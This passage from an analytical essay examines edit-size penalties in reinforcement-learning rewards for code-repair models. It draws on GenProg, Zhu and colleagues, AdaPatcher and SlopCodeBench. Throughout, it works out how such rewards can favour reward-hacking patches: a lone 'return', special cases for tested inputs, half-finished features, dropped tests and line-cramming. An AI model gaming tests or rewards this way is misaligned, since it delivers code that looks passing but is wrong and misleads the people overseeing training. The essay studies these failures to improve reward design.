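Earlier papers had asked why GenProg could fix bugs with simple patches when people had needed complex ones. Qi and colleagues answered that the simple patches didn't fix the defects, which did need complex ones. An earlier study had even found that people could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, with less effort, which is less surprising given that most of the patches were deletions. This is also a reason for caution about the reviewers who preferred smaller repairs in Zhu and colleagues' test, since a patch can be easy to review and still be wrong.

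Better tests ruled out GenProg's bad patches but didn't lead it to correct ones. When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches at all. A language model has an advantage over GenProg because it can write the missing logic once deleting code no longer earns a reward.

### How a size penalty ranks a bad small patch

Once the reward includes a size penalty, a deletion that passes the tests can beat a proper fix.

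Suppose a 100-token function rotates photos and crashes when a photo has no orientation data. The gold patch inserts 12 tokens to handle that case. A bad patch inserts a single `return` at the top, so the function never rotates anything. Both patches pass the tests, which check only that the program doesn't crash. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, the gold patch has an excess edit distance of 0 and scores 0.1. The bad patch has an excess of 1/101 − 12/112, or about −0.097, and scores 0.197. In a group with one of each, training favours the bad patch. EA-GRPO also favours it, giving it an advantage of +1 and the gold patch −1, because it ranks repairs that pass the tests by size alone.

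A one-line special case for the tested input would also score higher than the real fix. Trainers who have a gold patch can remove this bonus by counting any negative excess as zero, so that both patches get the same reward. The reward still wouldn't favor the real fix, and EA-GRPO can't use this correction because it has no gold patch to compare with.

It's hard to say how often this happens in training. On unfamiliar bugs, 8.5% of the passing repairs from Zhu and colleagues' four trained models changed fewer tokens than the reference. For the model trained to copy gold repairs, the share was 21.3%. Some of these may be neat alternative fixes, and some may exploit gaps in the tests. The little evidence on wrong patches that pass suggests they are not especially small, since the four that LeetCode's larger test set rejected in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* were unusually broad. Repository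 tasks also tend to have dozens of tests of existing behaviour, so a crude deletion is more likely to fail a test than it was for GenProg. I expect the danger to be greatest for crashes in lightly tested code.

### What later repair systems gained

The improvement over GenProg that Qi and colleagues report came from better candidate patches and better ways of choosing among them. Prophet, a system that learned the features of successful human patches rather than seeking the smallest change, produced correct patches for 14 of the same 105 defects.

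Some recent systems aim for small patches. AdaPatcher, for example, combines a bug locator with training on pairs of repairs that teaches the model to prefer small modifications. Zhu and colleagues tried AdaPatcher's preference-training stage on their own data, without the locator, and compared it with ordinary DPO.

| Training | Tests passed | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all weights | 78.7% | 0.092 |
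| AdaPatcher's method, all weights | 71.8% | 0.064 |
| AdaPatcher's method, LoRA at rank 64 | 78.3% | 0.082 |

Training the model to prefer small patches improved patch size, but when all weights were trained, the pass rate fell by about seven points. With LoRA, the pass rate barely fell, but the improvement in patch size was also much smaller. These results give no evidence that a preference for small patches produces correct repairs that other training would miss, although the test leaves out half of AdaPatcher.

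### When the right change is large

A fixed penalty per changed line is the simplest size penalty and the worst suited to a mix of small and large tasks. Suppose a correct patch earns 1, minus 0.003 for each changed line, and a failed patch earns 0. Any correct patch of more than 333 lines then scores below a failure. The table compares this penalty with three alternatives, assuming that the developers changed 3 lines for the bug and 480 for the larger task, and that the group-relative penalty has a weight of 0.05.

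| Penalty | 3-line fix | 60-line rewrite for the same bug | Correct 500-line change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 per line | 0.991 | 0.820 | −0.500 |
| 0.003 per line beyond the gold patch | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.940 |
| Relative to the group's other correct patches | 0.987 | 0.963 | 0.975 (if average for its group) |
| 0.003 per line, capped at 0.3 | 0.991 | 0.820 | 0.700 |

If three of eight rollouts complete the 500-line task, the fixed charge gives each success an advantage of −0.31 and each failure +0.19 before normalization, so training teaches the model to fail. Under the cap, each success gets +0.44 and each failure −0.26.

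Lowering the penalty to 0.001 per line raises the limit to 1,000 lines. But it also reduces the penalty for the 57 unnecessary lines in the rewrite to less than 0.06, so one rate can't suit both tasks.

Each alternative has a weakness. The gold patch may itself contain code that the task didn't need. A group-relative penalty only compares the model's attempts with each other, so if they are all bloated, the least bloated one still scores best. Under this cap, a patch of 100 lines scores the same as one of 5,000.

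None of the four penalties helps when the tests cover only part of a feature. If an issue asks for both import and export but the tests check only import, an agent that skips export writes a shorter patch and still passes. Three of the penalties then favour the half-finished feature over the complete one. The fourth, which counts only lines beyond the gold patch, comes closest to treating the two alike.

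Refactoring is a harder case because it changes the structure of code but not its behaviour. A pure refactoring has no fail-to-pass test, since the behavioural tests already pass before the agent starts. If the grade depends only on those tests, an empty patch passes, and any size penalty makes it the highest-scoring answer. Such tasks need another check that the agent did the refactoring.

Interface changes raise a similar problem. Say a team asks an agent to rename a misleading function that 40 files call. The proper change updates all 40 files, but the agent could instead add the new name and keep the old one as an alias, in two lines. For a public library the alias may be right, because other people's code uses the old name. Inside one company's application, the smaller diff is an unwanted workaround that leaves two names for the same function, the sort of compatibility code that Xiaomi's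 auditors complained about.

A per-line penalty on the whole diff especially discourages tests and documentation. Suppose an agent writes a 12-line fix, 40 lines of tests and 8 lines of documentation. At 0.003 per line, the penalty is 0.18, of which 0.144 is for the tests and documentation. If the grader discards test edits, the agent can drop those lines without risk of failing, while trimming the fix might break it. The agent would therefore learn to cut useful tests first, unless the trainer counts only source code.

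Researchers who propose edit penalties mostly respond to these problems by limiting their claims. Zhu and colleagues exclude new features and architectural refactoring, where "broader rewrites are intentional". Ke and colleagues confine their method to repairing functions and rely on EA-GRPO's threshold to protect correctness. They also concede that the best settings vary with dataset difficulty, and leave automatic tuning to future work. These responses are reasonable for bug repair, but they offer little guidance for training on a mixture of bugs, features and refactorings.

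### Do small patches add up to bad structure?

A reward is computed on one task at a time, but a codebase goes through many changes in a row. Suppose a code-search tool must eventually support six languages. Handling each one as a branch inside an existing function takes 20 lines, or 120 in total. A shared interface takes 50 lines to set up and 8 more per language, or 98 in total. But the first task needs only one language, which takes 20 lines with a branch and 58 with the interface. A size penalty on that task therefore rewards using branches, even though that design ends up longer and harder to extend.

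*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation. The specification covers only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to build on it at later checkpoints.

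They use two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. To calculate it, each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total function mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. A program with one 100-line function of complexity 12 (mass 120) and five 16-line functions of complexity 3 (mass 12 each) has an erosion of 120/180, or 0.67.

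Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The researchers then measured 473 human-maintained Python repositories in the same way.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The difference in levels is large, though the verbosity patterns were partly drawn from observed agent code, which biases that measure against agents. The difference in speed is harder to interpret because each step for an agent is a whole new set of requirements, while each step for a human repository is the gap between two sampled commits. The agents were also building small programs from scratch, while most of the repositories were already established.

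Orlanski and colleagues' explanation fits the worry about small patches: agents tend to insert new logic into existing functions when they could spread it over several focused ones. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Small edits weren't the only cause, though. The agent also made a bad rewrite, replacing a compact call to Python's standard argument parser with a hand-written loop containing two near-identical branches for each of seven options.

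The benchmark can't show whether small edits cause erosion, because the researchers varied the model, the agent software and the prompt, but never the size of the edits. As erosion rose, the share of the program changed per checkpoint fell from 97.4% early in a run to 29.5% late in it, but that share would fall in any growing program, regardless of how the agent edits.

The prompt experiment comes closest to testing the effect of rewarding small changes. One prompt told agents to focus only on the new features, which favours small changes, and to avoid oversized functions and group code sensibly, which favours good structure. With GPT-5.5, it cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where every test passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Quality still declined over time for most models, though GPT-5.4's improved. Because the prompt combined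 both kinds of instruction, it is impossible to tell which kind helped.

Another result gives slight support for keeping programs small. The total number of lines predicted the cost of the next checkpoint better than erosion did (correlations of 0.50 and 0.17). It also correlated weakly with a lower pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.21), while erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate (−0.02). However, later checkpoints have both longer programs and more accumulated requirements, so length may only reflect how far the agent has got.

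Edit-size penalties could plausibly degrade code structure, but this has not been tested. Agents already degrade structure when their instructions include no such penalty. Duplicating code makes their diffs longer than necessary, so a penalty could discourage duplication, and it could also discourage shared interfaces.

### What size measures miss

Dividing an edit's size by the program's length treats 1 changed line in a 3-line program the same as 10 changed lines in a 30-line program. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the second edit is arguably the greater burden for a maintainer. This flaw affects their averages of edit cost but not EA-GRPO. They also list it as a limitation of fix_p, but it doesn't affect that metric, because the program's length cancels when they divide the model's edit cost by the gold patch's. Fix_2 has a different distortion, since it allows one extra line on a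 one-line fix and ten on a ten-line fix.

Function length doesn't cancel out of Zhu and colleagues' reward, so the same unnecessary code is penalized more in a shorter function. The shortest function in their benchmark has 32 tokens and the longest has 364. If a model makes the one-token fix and adds 10 unnecessary tokens, its excess is about 0.23 in the shortest function and 0.03 in the longest, and the rewards are −0.13 and 0.07.

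Line counts are also easy to game. An agent can add up the positive numbers in a list with a four-line loop of 16 tokens or a one-line expression of 14 tokens. Under a line penalty, the second counts as a quarter of the size. That expression is readable, but the same penalty would also reward cramming a page of logic into one nested statement. Counting tokens removes most of the advantage of putting code on fewer lines. Counting characters, as *CROCODIL* does in part, adds an incentive to use short, cryptic names.

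Zhu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on measuring edit size in tokens by recalculating it in lines and in syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its layout. All three measures ranked the four training methods in the same order, and each alternative had a correlation of about 0.91 with the token measure across individual repairs. Their reinforcement-learning model averaged 0.6 excess lines, compared with 1.3 for DPO, so it wasn't just writing denser code. But its training measured edit size in tokens, and a model trained on line counts might well learn to fit more code on each line.

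More elaborate measures can do worse than simple ones. CodeBLEU scores the similarity of two programs partly by the runs of tokens they share. In two of Zhu and colleagues' examples, o4-mini fixed the bugs and renamed a few variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU scored the rewrites as the smaller edits, because renaming a variable breaks up many shared runs. The structural measures in *SlopCodeBench* would be no safer as rewards. Splitting a function of complexity 12 into two of complexity 6 can reduce erosion to zero without making the program easier to follow, and padding a program with lines that match no pattern lowers its verbosity score.

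The training data can hide all of these problems. Like Zhu and colleagues, Ke and colleagues planted their training bugs in working programs, so a size penalty rarely conflicted with correctness in either study. The good pass rates, including that of the edit-only reward, are therefore weak evidence about tasks where the two do conflict.

### A parallel with side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a version of this trade-off outside programming. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. Penalizing every change to the room would protect the vase, but it would also discourage the robot from moving the box. The robot might also try to stop people from changing anything.

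One proposed remedy is to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This helps in a room where other things are moving. In a repository where only the agent is working, doing nothing leaves the starting code, so the comparison is the same as the ordinary diff and the incentive to do nothing remains. The functions that *CROCODIL*'s model left unchanged may be an example of this incentive's effect. Comparing the result with a gold patch helps more, because the patch gives an estimate of how much change the task needed.

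Later impact measures are based on how much an action changes what the agent could still achieve. By that standard, the number of lines changed is a poor guide to harm. A team can revert a 500-line refactoring with one command, but a one-line change to a file format is much harder to undo once users have saved their work in the new format.
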